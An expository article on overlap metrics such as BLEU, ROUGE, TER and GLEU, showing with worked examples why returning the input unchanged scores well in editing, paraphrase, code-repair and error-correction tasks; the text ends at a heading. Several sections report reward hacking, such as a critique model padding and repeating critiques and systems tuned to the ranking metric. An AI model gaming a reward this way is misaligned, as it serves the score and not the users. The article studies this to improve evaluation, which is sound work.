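# Overlap metrics as optimisation targets and the copying of inputs

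## Overlap metrics and the ways models are optimised against them

An overlap metric scores machine-written text by counting the words, or runs of words, that it shares with an answer somebody prepared in advance. Researchers have used these metrics since the early 2000s to evaluate translation, summarisation and other language tasks, mostly because they need very little computation. They have a known weakness on tasks where a good answer closely resembles the input. Suppose a program has to simplify the sentence "The committee, which met on Tuesday, approved the budget." A helpful answer would be "The committee met on Tuesday. It approved the budget." But if the prepared answer changes only one word, to "The committee, which met on Tuesday, passed the budget," a program that returns the original sentence untouched matches it everywhere except at that word and outscores the helpful answer.

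Unchanged inputs can outscore human rewrites on real data too. In *BLEU is Not Suitable for the Evaluation of Text Simplification*, Sulem, Abend and Rappoport (2018) had four annotators split long sentences into shorter ones and scored the results with BLEU, the best-known overlap metric, on a scale of 0 to 100. With eight prepared answers per sentence, the originals scored 94.63 and the human rewrites averaged 73.03. With one prepared answer, the scores were 59.85 and 43.90. Human raters saw a much smaller gap. On five-point scales, they gave the rewrites 4.43 for grammar and 4.70 for preserving the meaning, compared with 4.80 and 5.00 for the originals. These numbers come from only 70 sentences, but the BLEU gap was about the same on the full set of 359.

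### Inputs, references and tasks that change little

The input, or source, is the text a model receives to rewrite, correct, translate or summarise. A reference is an answer, written by a person or sometimes by another model, that the metric compares with the output. A dataset may supply one or several references per input.

In many tasks, the input and reference are nearly the same text. In *Text Generation with Text-Editing Models*, Malmi, Dong and colleagues (2022) group together grammatical error correction, simplification, style transfer, sentence fusion (joining two sentences into one) and the automatic repair of machine translations. For such tasks they recommend models that predict edits to the input over models that write every word from scratch. The case for edit-predicting models is stronger the more the two texts overlap. Copying most of the input is therefore correct in these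 tasks, but it becomes a problem when the model also copies the part that needed changing.

One simple check is to score a copy baseline, which returns every input unchanged. *Revisiting non-English Text Simplification*, a 2023 benchmark, reports this baseline alongside trained models and notes that it earns high BLEU because complex and simple sentences share so many words. If a system scores below the baseline, that casts doubt on both the system and the metric.

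### BLEU, ROUGE and edit rate

Papineni (2002) presented BLEU as a cheap, fast way to evaluate machine translation. Its unit is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive words. For each length from one to four, BLEU computes the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference. This share, written $p_n$, is a precision, because the denominator counts what the output contains. The matches are clipped: an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. Without clipping, the output "the the the the" would get a perfect one-word precision against any reference containing "the". The full formula is

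$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\right), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ the length of the closest reference. With the usual equal weights, $w_n = 1/4$, the exponential is the geometric mean of the four precisions, so one very low precision drags down the whole score. BP is the brevity penalty. Precision on its own would favour a system that printed only the few words it was sure of; with the penalty, an output half as long as its reference keeps about 37% of its score. Papineni wrote that the penalty "prevents cheating", so gaming was a concern from the start.

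Lin, in *ROUGE*, turned the fraction round for summaries. Lin wanted to replace manual grading in the Document Understanding Conference, a large summarisation evaluation, where even simple human judgements would have taken more than 3,000 hours. ROUGE-N is n-gram recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that turn up in the output:

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\text{matching n-grams}}{\text{all n-grams in the references}}$$

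ROUGE-L instead uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The outputs "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one two-word sequence with it, so ROUGE-2 scores them equally. ROUGE-L gives the first 3/4 and the second 2/4. The general version of ROUGE-L balances recall against precision, but the conference used a setting that counted only recall. Extra words do not lower the score in that setting, which is tolerable when the task fixes the length of the summary but risky otherwise.

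Translation Edit Rate, or TER, estimates how much work a human editor would need to turn a translation into the reference. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, define it as

$$\text{TER} = \frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{average number of words in the references}}$$

An edit inserts, deletes or substitutes one word, or moves a whole phrase, and each counts as one. A lower score is better. In one example, a fluent translation says "the Saudis" where the reference has "Saudi Arabia", puts "this week" at the front and omits "American". The translation means almost the same thing as the reference, but it needs four edits for the reference's thirteen words, a score of 31%.

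Snover and colleagues also had annotators create a custom reference for each output by editing it just enough to make it fluent and correct. The average edit rate fell from 49.6 to 33.5, so about a third of the measured error came from the choice of reference. The researchers left the custom references out of the edit rate's denominator because otherwise "crafty annotators could favor long targeted references" to lower the rate.

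None of the three formulas includes the input. This did little harm in translation, since a German sentence left untranslated shares few words with an English reference. It began to matter when researchers applied BLEU to simplification and error correction, where the input already closely resembles the reference. *Translate or Simplify First* (2026) still repeats the warning that BLEU fails to capture simplicity, although simplification researchers now widely use SARI, which is computed partly from the input.

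### Four ways a score shapes a system

The lightest use of a metric is to choose among finished systems. The yearly WMT translation competition did this in 2025, when 36 teams entered and the budget for human evaluation could not cover them all. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers used automatic scores to select systems for human evaluation, typically 18 per language pair. The rest kept their automatic rank as the official result. For most languages the organisers combined several learned metrics, but for Bhojpuri and Maasai they used only chrF++, an overlap score based on short character sequences and words, although they acknowledged that it correlates poorly with human judgement. WMT (2026) has since announced that humans will evaluate every submission except obviously broken ones, with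 no preliminary automatic ranking.

Developers also use the score while building a model. Training produces checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages, and developers commonly keep the one that scores best on held-out examples. They also use the score to choose settings, a process called tuning. Some systems fit their internal weights to the metric; one of the simplifiers in the comparison by Sulem and colleagues was a translation system tuned against SARI. Each choice may be harmless, but the effects add up. Someone who tries ten settings and saves twenty checkpoints for each has picked one model out of two hundred, and it may have scored best partly because its quirks suit the metric.

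In best-of-n selection, the system samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. A live system has no reference to score against, so it needs a substitute. One is quality estimation, which scores a translation from the input and output alone. Another is minimum Bayes risk decoding, which compares each sampled answer with the others and keeps the one that agrees best with them. Kocmi and colleagues warn that automatic rankings may favour systems that use either method. Developers can also fine-tune the model on the selected outputs, so that it learns to produce more text like them. Lambert (2025) discusses this technique, called rejection sampling, alongside best-of-n in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

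In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, the metric scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The appeal is that the model can be trained on the metric used to evaluate it, such as BLEU, whereas ordinary training teaches it to predict the next word of a reference. Gehrmann (2025) recounts in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that researchers in the mid-2010s used reinforcement learning to train directly on overlap scores in translation, image captioning and summarisation.

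### Policies, rewards and the KL penalty

In this setting, the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the input and the text so far. The reward is a numerical score for an output's quality, which can come from a formula such as BLEU or from a reward model, a separate network trained to predict human preferences.

Many recent experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each input the model samples a group of outputs, and the algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group:

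$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Outputs with a positive $A_k$ become more likely and those with a negative $A_k$ less likely. Suppose four outputs earn BLEU scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The mean is 0.3, and the values of $A_k$ are roughly −0.8, −0.8, 0 and +1.6. If the output that scored 0.5 was an unchanged copy of the input, this step makes copying more likely. If all four outputs were the same copy, their rewards would be equal, so the reward would not move a model that always copies away from copying.

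Dividing by the spread matters when developers add several rewards together. In text-generation experiments with Llama, *MO-GRPO* (2025) found that standard GRPO overfitted to a reward called TRank, to the detriment of BLEURT, a learned measure of text quality. TRank varied more between outputs, so it supplied most of the training signal.

Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward, a cost for moving away from the starting model's output probabilities. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual objective, which in simplified notation is

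$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \, \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \right]$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the output, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ the model before this stage began. $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalised. In practice, software estimates the penalty token by token from the difference in log-probability. If the starting model gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the trained model now gives it 0.8, the penalty for that token is $\beta \ln 4$, or about $1.4\beta$. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) explains that the penalty is meant to stop the model drifting towards text that scores highly but reads badly. Some recent training recipes leave it out, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). The penalty gives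 only limited protection against copying, because it measures distance from the starting model. If that model already copies often, more copying adds little to the penalty.

### Misjudging an output and teaching a habit

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality one cares about. For example, developers compute BLEU because they cannot directly compute how good a simplification is. Goodhart's law, in the wording Gehrmann uses, is that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. In machine learning, this can happen through reward hacking, where the model raises the proxy score in ways that do not serve the intended goal or that damage it. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes the typical pattern in image generation, where the reward keeps rising late in training while the images fill with artefacts and garish colours.

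Models trained with early overlap rewards produced text that maximised the score but was not fluent, which a reader notices at once. Copying is harder to spot because a copied sentence is as fluent as the input, so a fluency check will often miss it.

A metric can also misjudge outputs without affecting how they are produced. The annotators who split sentences for Sulem and colleagues followed written guidelines and had no reason to care about BLEU, so their low scores did not make them split less. *Simplify-This* (2026) found a similar problem with prompted language models. Some matched or beat specially trained models on LENS, a learned simplification score, but usually with a high share of outputs identical to the input. An error like this can rank the wrong system first, but it doesn't change the models, and researchers can correct it afterwards by counting the copies.

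When the score is used for training, the model can learn to make the same error repeatedly. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes this happening in a model that writes critiques of answers. The reward was recall, the share of points in a human critique that the model's critique also covered. The model learned to write far too many critiques, and its training reward rose while its benchmark results fell. The researchers switched to a measure that balances recall with precision, but after longer training the model learned to raise its score by repeating identical critiques. Correcting the scores afterwards would not have removed either behaviour.

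Kocmi and colleagues report that some 2025 entrants had optimised their systems for the metrics used in the ranking, and that some had used one of the judging methods directly as a reward. A high score on a metric is weak evidence of quality when the system was optimised for that metric.

A crude reward does not always do damage, though. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used BLEU as the reward in GRPO for general instruction following, and their models were competitive with ones trained on a learned reward model. A high-scoring copy baseline shows that copying would be rewarded. Whether a model learns to copy depends on how often it samples copies during training and on how its other outputs score. Testing this requires training the same model with and without the metric in the reward and counting the copies.

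## Why an unchanged input scores well

A single sentence, short enough to score by hand, shows how much credit an overlap metric can give for words left unchanged.

### One sentence scored by hand

Suppose an editing dataset contains this pair:

- Input: "The committee will commence the review of the new rules on Monday"
- Reference: "The committee will begin the review of the new rules on Monday"

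The copy baseline differs from the reference in one word out of twelve. Another system returns "The committee will start reviewing the new rules on Monday", which keeps the meaning and is easier to read. The table shows how many n-grams in each output match the reference, and the resulting BLEU scores.

| | Unchanged input | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| One-word matches | 11/12 | 8/10 |
| Two-word matches | 9/11 | 6/9 |
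| Three-word matches | 7/10 | 4/8 |
| Four-word matches | 5/9 | 2/7 |
| Geometric mean | 0.735 | 0.525 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.819 |
| BLEU (0 to 100) | 73.5 | 43.0 |

In the unchanged input, everything matches the reference except "commence" and the runs that contain it, which are two two-word runs, three three-word runs and four four-word runs. The rewrite has "start reviewing" where the reference has "begin the review of", so every run containing either new word fails to match. At ten words, the rewrite is also shorter than the reference, and the brevity penalty lowers its score by another 18%. Even without the penalty, the rewrite would score 52.5, which is 21 points below the unchanged input.

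ROUGE-L and TER both rank the unchanged input above the rewrite. For ROUGE-L, the unchanged input has eleven of the reference's twelve words in the right order, and the rewrite has eight. For TER, turning the input into the reference takes one edit, an edit rate of 8%, while the rewrite needs four, or 33%.

Scoring a few more variations on the input makes the pattern clearer:

| Change to the input | BLEU |
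|---|---|
| None | 73.5 |
| "start" for "commence" | 73.5 |
| "cancel" for "commence" | 73.5 |
| "begin" for "commence", "regulations" for "rules" | 76.9 |
| "start" for "commence", "regulations" for "rules" | 46.6 |

Three of these outputs tie at 73.5, although one is the unchanged input, one makes a good change and one says that the review is off. They tie because each has a single non-matching word in the same position. The output in the last row makes two reasonable changes and scores lowest. With one reference, an edit raises the score only if the reference makes the same edit. A different edit in the same place does not change the score, and an edit anywhere else lowers it.

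### What sets the copy's score

A metric $M$ gives an output $o$ the score $M(o, R)$ against a set of references $R$. The copy baseline returns the input $x$, so its score is $M(x, R)$, the overlap between the input and the references. This score doesn't depend on any model, so anyone with the dataset can compute it before training anything, and it stays the same when better models arrive.

An unchanged input scores higher when the text is longer. If the reference changes one word near the middle, the unchanged input scores 73.5 at twelve words, 88.4 at twenty-four and 94.5 at forty-eight. An output that replaced that word with a wrong one would get the same score.

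*Excision Score* (Gruzinov, Sycheva and colleagues, 2025) makes the general argument with a hypothetical document that has a long opening, which both the reference and the system leave unchanged, and a short ending that needs replacing. The reference supplies the right ending and the system supplies a completely wrong one. As the shared opening grows, BLEU, ROUGE, chrF and similarity scores based on edit distance all approach their maximum. Gruzinov and colleagues think a system that only copies its input should get a bad score, such as zero, and they point out that a metric that ignores the input cannot identify such a system. They also cite a benchmark that Logan and colleagues built in 2022 for updating outdated facts in a text, where copying the old text scored 77.4 on ROUGE without updating any facts.

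Extra references can raise the copy's score too. Suppose the committee example had a second reference, from an annotator who kept "commence" but replaced "rules" with "regulations". Every run of up to four words in the input would then occur in at least one of the references. The unchanged input would score a perfect 100, even though both annotators thought it needed a change, and the rewrite would stay at 43.0.

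This helps explain why unchanged sentences scored much higher with eight references than with one in the comparison by Sulem and colleagues. The type of reference probably matters too. The single reference came from Simple Wikipedia, while crowd workers wrote the other eight. The crowd workers' references stay close to the input because they mostly swap words, without splitting sentences or deleting content.

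### Paraphrasing

A paraphrase generation system has to restate a sentence in different words, so returning the sentence unchanged fails the task. Mao and Lee (2019), in *Polly Want a Cracker*, scored the unchanged inputs on three datasets and compared the scores with the best published results of the time. Besides BLEU, they used METEOR, an overlap metric that can also match word stems and synonyms.

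| Dataset | BLEU, copy | BLEU, best published | METEOR, copy | METEOR, best published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 65.26 | 45.74 | 41.73 | 20.18 |
| Quora | 41.59 | 43.54 | 38.60 | 33.6 |
| MSCOCO | 19.0 | 44.0 | 23.9 | 34.7 |

On the Twitter data, copying the input scored almost 20 BLEU points higher than the best trained system and doubled its METEOR score. On Quora, copying scored higher on METEOR and came close on BLEU. On MSCOCO, it scored far lower on both. The trained systems date from 2018 and 2019, so their scores don't show what current models can do, but the copy scores would be the same today.

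Much of the difference comes from how each dataset was collected. The Twitter pairs are tweets that link to the same web page, and the Quora pairs are questions with the same meaning. MSCOCO is an image-captioning dataset, and researchers had treated separate captions of the same picture as paraphrases. Two people describing a photograph may choose different details as well as different words. Turning an MSCOCO input into its reference takes about 70 edits per 100 reference words, compared with 42 for Twitter and 45 for Quora.

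Copying scores badly on MSCOCO partly because many of its pairs aren't really paraphrases. When human raters in an earlier study judged how relevant the paired sentences were to each other, MSCOCO averaged 3.38 out of 5 and Quora 4.82. The low copy score therefore doesn't show that MSCOCO is the better test, since a low score is only reassuring if the references are also good answers.

The earlier papers hadn't said which sentences they tested on, so Mao and Lee scored unchanged inputs on the full Quora and Twitter datasets, then on hundreds of random test sets of the size those papers had used. Scores varied little between samples. On Twitter, the lowest was 74.01 BLEU, which is higher than the score on the full data. On Quora, the highest was 43.12, just under the best published result. The choice of test sentences is therefore unlikely to explain the Twitter result.

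They also cut words from the start of each copied sentence. On Twitter, the fragments still beat the best published BLEU score with 42% of the input removed, and the best METEOR score with 56% removed. On Quora, however, removing a little over 10% left the METEOR score 3.8% below the best system's. A tweet missing its first half is not a paraphrase and usually not even a sentence, so its score must come from the words that happen to overlap, rather than from being a cautious but readable answer.

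Mao and Lee suggested that the trained systems might have been parroting their inputs, or that BLEU and METEOR might be unsuitable for paraphrasing. Their results don't show which is right, because they describe only the metrics and the data, not any trained model. The earlier papers had printed too few example outputs to show how much their systems copied.

### Simplification and sentence splitting

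The problem had come up in simplification three years earlier, in 2016, when Xu and colleagues argued, according to Sulem and colleagues, that BLEU gives high scores to outputs close or identical to the input, especially with several references. Sulem and colleagues then tested whether BLEU mostly measures conservatism. They ranked seven sets of outputs by BLEU and again by how few character edits separated each output from its input. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.86 with one reference and 0.82 with eight, on a scale where 1 means identical order. BLEU's correlation with human ratings of simplicity was negative, at −0.81 and −0.59 respectively. The exact values deserve little weight because there were only seven sets, one of which was the copy baseline itself. When the researchers added outputs that split sentences, BLEU's correlation with closeness to the input fell to between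 0.5 and 0.6, and its correlation with simplicity stayed negative.

If none of the references splits a sentence, a system that splits will naturally lose. To test whether this explained BLEU's low scores for simpler output, Sulem and colleagues used their own human-made splits as references for six systems that specialise in splitting. Systems with simpler output still tended to get lower BLEU scores, with a correlation of −0.70. On individual sentences, BLEU's correlation with simplicity was weakly positive, at 0.17, but closeness to the input did slightly better, at 0.21, and needs no references. Closeness to the input also correlated better with meaning preservation, at 0.66 compared with 0.43.

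That last result suggests why conservative outputs can deserve some credit. Many simplification systems of the period garbled the sentences they changed, and leaving a sentence alone at least preserves it. In a sentence-splitting experiment in *Split and Rephrase* (Aharoni and Goldberg, 2018), returning each long sentence whole scored 55.67 BLEU, even though it did none of the splitting. The best earlier text-only system had scored 48.92.

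Aharoni and Goldberg then trained simple neural models that scored 77.48, much higher than copying, but 99% of the short sentences in the test set also appeared in the training data. The models had memorised facts about each person or place and reproduced them. Given the input "Alan Shepard Alan Shepard Alan Shepard", one model generated the claims that Alan Shepard was dead and had been a test pilot.

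The researchers divided the data again so that no fact appeared in both training and test sets. The copy baseline scored 55.66, almost the same as before, because the overlap between inputs and references hadn't changed. The trained models' scores fell sharply, to between 5 and 7 for the plain ones and 24.97 for the best model, which could copy individual words from the input. In a manual check of that model's output, only 11 of 54 short sentences were correct, and 36 contained facts the input didn't support. A reader would probably prefer the untouched original to these outputs, so it is defensible to rank the copy above the models, as BLEU did. However, the copy's score doesn't show that it did none of the task.

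Aharoni and Goldberg also took the high copy score as a sign that many words in a good answer come straight from the input, so they added the word-copying mechanism to the models. On the original data, it raised BLEU from 77.48 to 87.45. The manual check found fewer errors in the models with the mechanism, so at least part of the gain was real. Copying the right words into new, shorter sentences is part of the task, but an overlap metric gives the same credit for copying the whole sentence.

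### Code repair and code review

A bug fix may change only a few tokens in a function, so the input and reference are often nearly identical. *CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) includes a copy baseline in its benchmark for repairing Java functions. Each input is a function before a bug-fixing change on GitHub, and the reference is the same function after the change. The main measure is accuracy, the share of outputs identical to the developer's fix, so copying the buggy function has an accuracy of zero.

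On functions of up to 50 tokens, the copy scored 78.06 BLEU, above all three trained models. The most accurate of them, CodeBERT, scored 77.42 and reproduced the developer's fix 16.4% of the time. On functions of 51 to 100 tokens, the copy scored 90.91. CodeBERT scored slightly higher, at 91.07, but its accuracy fell to 5.2%. The longer functions were harder to repair but gave higher BLEU scores, as one would expect if most of the score comes from code that didn't need to change.

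Saberi and Fard (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Syntactical Information for Pre-Trained Programming Language Models*, warn that either measure can mislead on its own, and give the high score of the copy as their example. Their results for the shorter functions include several later systems:

| System | Identical to the developer's fix | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| NSEdit | 24.04% | 71.06 |
| CoTexT | 22.64% | 77.91 |
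| CodeBERTER | 17.8% | 78.2 |
| CodeBERT | 16.4% | 77.42 |
| Unchanged buggy code | 0% | 78.06 |

NSEdit, which predicts where to edit, reproduced the most fixes but had the lowest BLEU score, so a developer choosing among these systems by BLEU would pass over it. Saberi and Fard's CodeBERTER had the highest BLEU, but it beat the unchanged code by only 0.14 points. Accuracy counts a working fix as wrong if it differs from the developer's, so the true repair rates may be higher.

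CodeBERT did not always copy its input, although its score of 77.42 was close to the copy's 78.06. A model that always copied would have had an accuracy of zero, and CodeBERT matched the developer's fix in about one case in six. Those outputs overlap completely with their references, which should have raised its score above the copy's. Since its score was lower, its other outputs must, taken together, have been further from the references than the buggy code was. CodeBERT was evidently changing a good deal of code, often wrongly. Counting the outputs identical to their inputs would show how often it copied.

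An unchanged input scores poorly when the output should be in a different language. Lu and colleagues also tested translation between Java and C#, which have similar syntax, and discarded function pairs with too few tokens in common. The copy baseline still scored only 18.54 in one direction and 18.69 in the other, compared with 79.92 and 72.14 for CodeBERT.

Code review is an intermediate case. In *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2022) trained a model called CodeReviewer to revise code in response to a reviewer's comment. Copying the submitted code scored 58.75 BLEU with no exact matches. The three trained models they report scored 77.03, 80.82 and 82.61, with exact matches in 15.08%, 24.41% and 30.32% of cases. BLEU and exact match rank the trained models in the same order, but Li and colleagues consider exact match more important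 because a small difference in code can stop it compiling or running.

The copy score is a baseline for interpreting the other scores. CodeReviewer's BLEU of 82.61 is less impressive than it sounds, because a system that ignores the reviewer and returns the code unchanged scores 58.75. CodeReviewer covered about 58% of the distance from there to 100. On the longer CodeXGLUE functions, a score of 82.61 would be eight points lower than the score for copying the input.

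### Missing and reported baselines

Many papers have left out the copy score. In *Previously on... Automating Code Review*, Heumüller and Ortmeier (2025) searched 691 publications and examined 24 studies published between May 2015 and April 2024. They write that, for the task of revising code, none of the articles included a baseline that leaves the code unchanged. This is slightly too strong, since the CodeReviewer paper, one of the 24, reports the copy's score for that task. The baseline still seems to have been rare, though their statement covers only code review and not bug-repair benchmarks such as CodeXGLUE.

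Results are hard to interpret without the unchanged input's score. Heumüller and Ortmeier found BLEU scores between 69 and 82 for code revision and could conclude only that performance was fairly consistent. In one of the surveyed studies, from 2021, Tufano and colleagues compared a model that was given the reviewer's comment with one that wasn't. The comment raised exact matches from 3% to 12%, but BLEU rose only from 77 to 81. A 2022 study by the same group used CodeBLEU, a variant that also compares the structure of the code. The model given comments had 14% exact matches and a CodeBLEU of 81, while the model without them had 5% and 82. Tufano and colleagues explained that the scores are close because typical changes are so small that almost any small edit scores well.

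Heumüller and Ortmeier recommend reporting the score of unchanged code, which would show whether a model has improved the code or just "moved sideways". One metric in their survey, EditProgress, has the comparison built in. It was introduced in 2023 by Zhou and colleagues and counts the edits needed to reach the reference from the submitted code ($k_1$) and from the model's output ($k_2$):

$$\text{EditProgress} = \frac{k_1 - k_2}{k_1}$$

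If the submitted code needs four edits to match the reference and the output needs three, the model's EditProgress is 25%. An unchanged copy always scores zero, and an output scores below zero if it is further from the reference than the input was. The ranking of systems changed when Zhou and colleagues used EditProgress. For revision without a reviewer's comment, the system with the highest EditProgress was not among the top three for exact matches. EditProgress still depends on the reference, so a model that replaces a faulty line with a good one the developer didn't choose may get no credit or even a negative score.

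Recent papers on editing models are more likely to account for copying. *HyperEdit* (2025) notes that unchanged tokens usually make up most of the output, so ordinary metrics can be high even when the edit has failed. It therefore applies BLEU and ROUGE-L only to the edited passages. *Reviser* (2026), which trains small models to edit text through cursor movements, includes copying the input as a baseline. It also tests for unnecessary edits by giving each model the finished reference as input and recording how often the model leaves it unchanged. A model that always copied its input would get a perfect score on this test, so the result means little without a check that the model edits text that needs editing.

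*Causal Edit Serialization* (2026) reports the share of outputs that are copies. That figure includes cases where the model produced an invalid edit and the software returned the source text instead, so a high rate can reflect failed edits as well as a preference for leaving text alone. For models fine-tuned on an editing dataset, it also reports how often the output ends up closer to the reference than the input was, and how often it ends up further away:

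$$\Pr[d(\hat{y}, y^*) < d(x, y^*)] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr[d(\hat{y}, y^*) > d(x, y^*)]$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\hat{y}$ the output, $y^*$ the reference and $d$ the number of token edits between two texts. A copy of the input counts towards neither rate. Reporting both rates distinguishes a model that rarely edits from one that edits often and does as much harm as good, even though both could have the same average BLEU score. *Causal Edit Serialization* acknowledges that such measures can still count an acceptable revision as harmful when it differs from the reference.

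## Why correction systems leave errors alone when references are few

A grammatical error correction system takes a sentence, often one written by a language learner, and returns a corrected version. Most of the words should stay the same, so BLEU also gives an untouched sentence a high score here. Researchers therefore usually score the edits a system makes, which gives no credit for an untouched sentence. Systems can still score better by making few edits, because an edit gets credit only if it appears in a reference, and a handful of references contains few of the corrections a competent editor might make.

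### Scoring edits instead of words

Suppose a learner writes "He go to school by the bus yesterday" and the reference is "He went to school by bus yesterday". The reference contains two edits: "went" replaces "go", and "the" disappears. A system returns "He went to the school by the bus yesterday". One of its two edits matches the reference (a true positive, TP), the added "the" doesn't (a false positive, FP), and it missed one of the reference's edits (a false negative, FN). Precision $P$ is the share of the system's edits that match, and recall $R$ is the share of the reference's edits that the system found. Both are 1/2 here. The F-score combines them:

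$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{P \cdot R}{\beta^2 P + R}, \qquad F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,\text{TP}}{1.25\,\text{TP} + \text{FP} + 0.25\,\text{FN}}$$

According to the survey *Grammatical Error Correction* (2022), the usual setting is $\beta = 0.5$, which weights precision twice as much as recall. In the second formula, a wrong edit adds four times as much to the denominator as a missed error. Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi (2024) explain in *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* that precision gets more weight because in practice a missed error does less harm than a wrong correction, and learners in particular should not receive wrong feedback.

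Two programs compute this score. M² is the standard for the CoNLL-2014 test set, which has 1,312 sentences from essays by students in Singapore. ERRANT is the standard for BEA-2019, a larger collection. One correction can often be divided into edits in several ways. M² uses the division that best matches the reference, while ERRANT divides the correction by linguistic rules and also sorts the edits by type. If a sentence has several references, M² compares the correction with each one and keeps the best result.

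F0.5 can rank a cautious system above one that fixes far more errors. Suppose the references contain 100 edits. A cautious system makes 20 edits, of which 14 match, and scores 0.389. A bolder one makes 80, of which 32 match, and scores 0.381. If half of each system's unmatched edits were valid corrections missing from the references, and the scorer accepted them, the cautious system would score 0.47 and the bolder one 0.67.

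GLEU, the usual metric for JFLEG, a test set of more fluent corrections, goes back to counting n-grams but takes the input into account. It has BLEU's formula with a different precision:

$$p_n = \frac{\text{matches with the reference} - \text{matches with the input but not the reference}}{\text{all } n\text{-grams in the output}}$$

This is the revised version that Napoles, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2016) published in *GLEU Without Tuning*, because the original had a penalty weight that needed resetting whenever the number of references changed. Applied to the sentence about the committee, whose reference has "begin" for "commence", it gives these scores:

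| Output | BLEU | GLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged input | 73.5 | 39.2 |
| "start" for "commence" | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| "cancel" for "commence" | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| "will start reviewing the new rules" | 43.0 | 43.0 |

GLEU penalises a system for keeping words that the reference changed, so it scores the unchanged input below the rewrite, whereas BLEU scored the input 30 points higher. However, the rewrite itself scores no better than it did under BLEU. GLEU still treats "start" and "cancel" alike, and a good edit still loses points where the reference made no change.

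### When leaving an error alone pays

Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, worked out when a system gains by doing nothing. Suppose it has found a phrase that looks wrong. Three probabilities matter:

- $p_{\text{detect}}$, the probability that the phrase really is an error
- $p_{\text{correct}}$, the probability that the system's correction is valid
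- $p_{\text{coverage}}$, the reference coverage, which is the probability that a valid correction is among the references

If the system leaves the phrase alone, it gets credit only if the phrase was right all along, which has probability $1 - p_{\text{detect}}$. If it makes a correction, the correction has to be valid and also appear in a reference. Leaving the phrase alone therefore pays when

$$p_{\text{correct}} \cdot p_{\text{coverage}} < 1 - p_{\text{detect}}$$

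Suppose a system is 80% sure it has found an error and has a 60% chance of correcting it properly. Leaving the phrase alone scores 0.20 on average. With coverage of 0.3, correcting it scores 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so the system does better by leaving it. With coverage of 0.9, correcting it scores 0.54. Correcting scores higher only when coverage is above one third. But the person who wrote the sentence is better off with the correction in both cases, because it gives a 60% chance of a good phrase and leaving the phrase alone gives 20%.

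Choshen and Abend add a version for scores that punish wrong corrections. If $\alpha$ is the size of the penalty relative to the reward for a valid correction, leaving the phrase pays when

$$p_{\text{correct}} \, p_{\text{coverage}} - \alpha\,(1 - p_{\text{correct}} \, p_{\text{coverage}}) < 1 - p_{\text{detect}}$$

At a coverage of 0.9 and a penalty half the size of the reward, correcting is worth 0.54 − 0.23 = 0.31, which is still more than the 0.20 for leaving the phrase alone. If the penalty equals the reward, correcting is worth only 0.08, so the system scores better by leaving the phrase alone. With that penalty, the two choices would tie even if the references covered every valid correction. Some of the system's caution therefore comes from penalising mistakes, which users may want. Low coverage makes the system more cautious because valid corrections missing from the references are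 also penalised.

F0.5 doesn't fit either inequality exactly, because it gives no credit for leaving a correct phrase alone. By its formula, on a large test set with fixed references, one more edit raises the score only if its chance of matching is above 0.8 times the system's current score. For a system scoring 0.40, the threshold is 0.32, so, as before, an edit with a 0.18 chance of matching lowers the score and one with a 0.54 chance raises it. For a system scoring 0.75, the threshold is 0.60 and both edits lower the score.

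The derivation also treats coverage as fixed for each phrase, whereas a system can choose which correction to offer. If a share $p$ of editors would make a particular correction, the chance that at least one of $M$ references contains it is $1 - (1-p)^M$:

| Share of editors who would make the correction | 2 references | 10 references | 20 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51% | 97% | over 99% |
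| 10% | 19% | 65% | 88% |
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 18% |

Adding references soon makes popular corrections safe, but rare ones stay risky even with as many references as a researcher can realistically collect. These figures also assume that the scorer keeps the best-matching reference, as M² does. *A Formal Framework for Fluency-based Multi-Reference Evaluation in Grammatical Error Correction* (Klinger, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares this with averaging, GLEU's standard method, and two other ways of combining references. Under averaging, an output identical to one reference can lose points for differing from the others, so extra references do not raise the expected score of an unusual but valid correction.

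### A long tail of valid corrections

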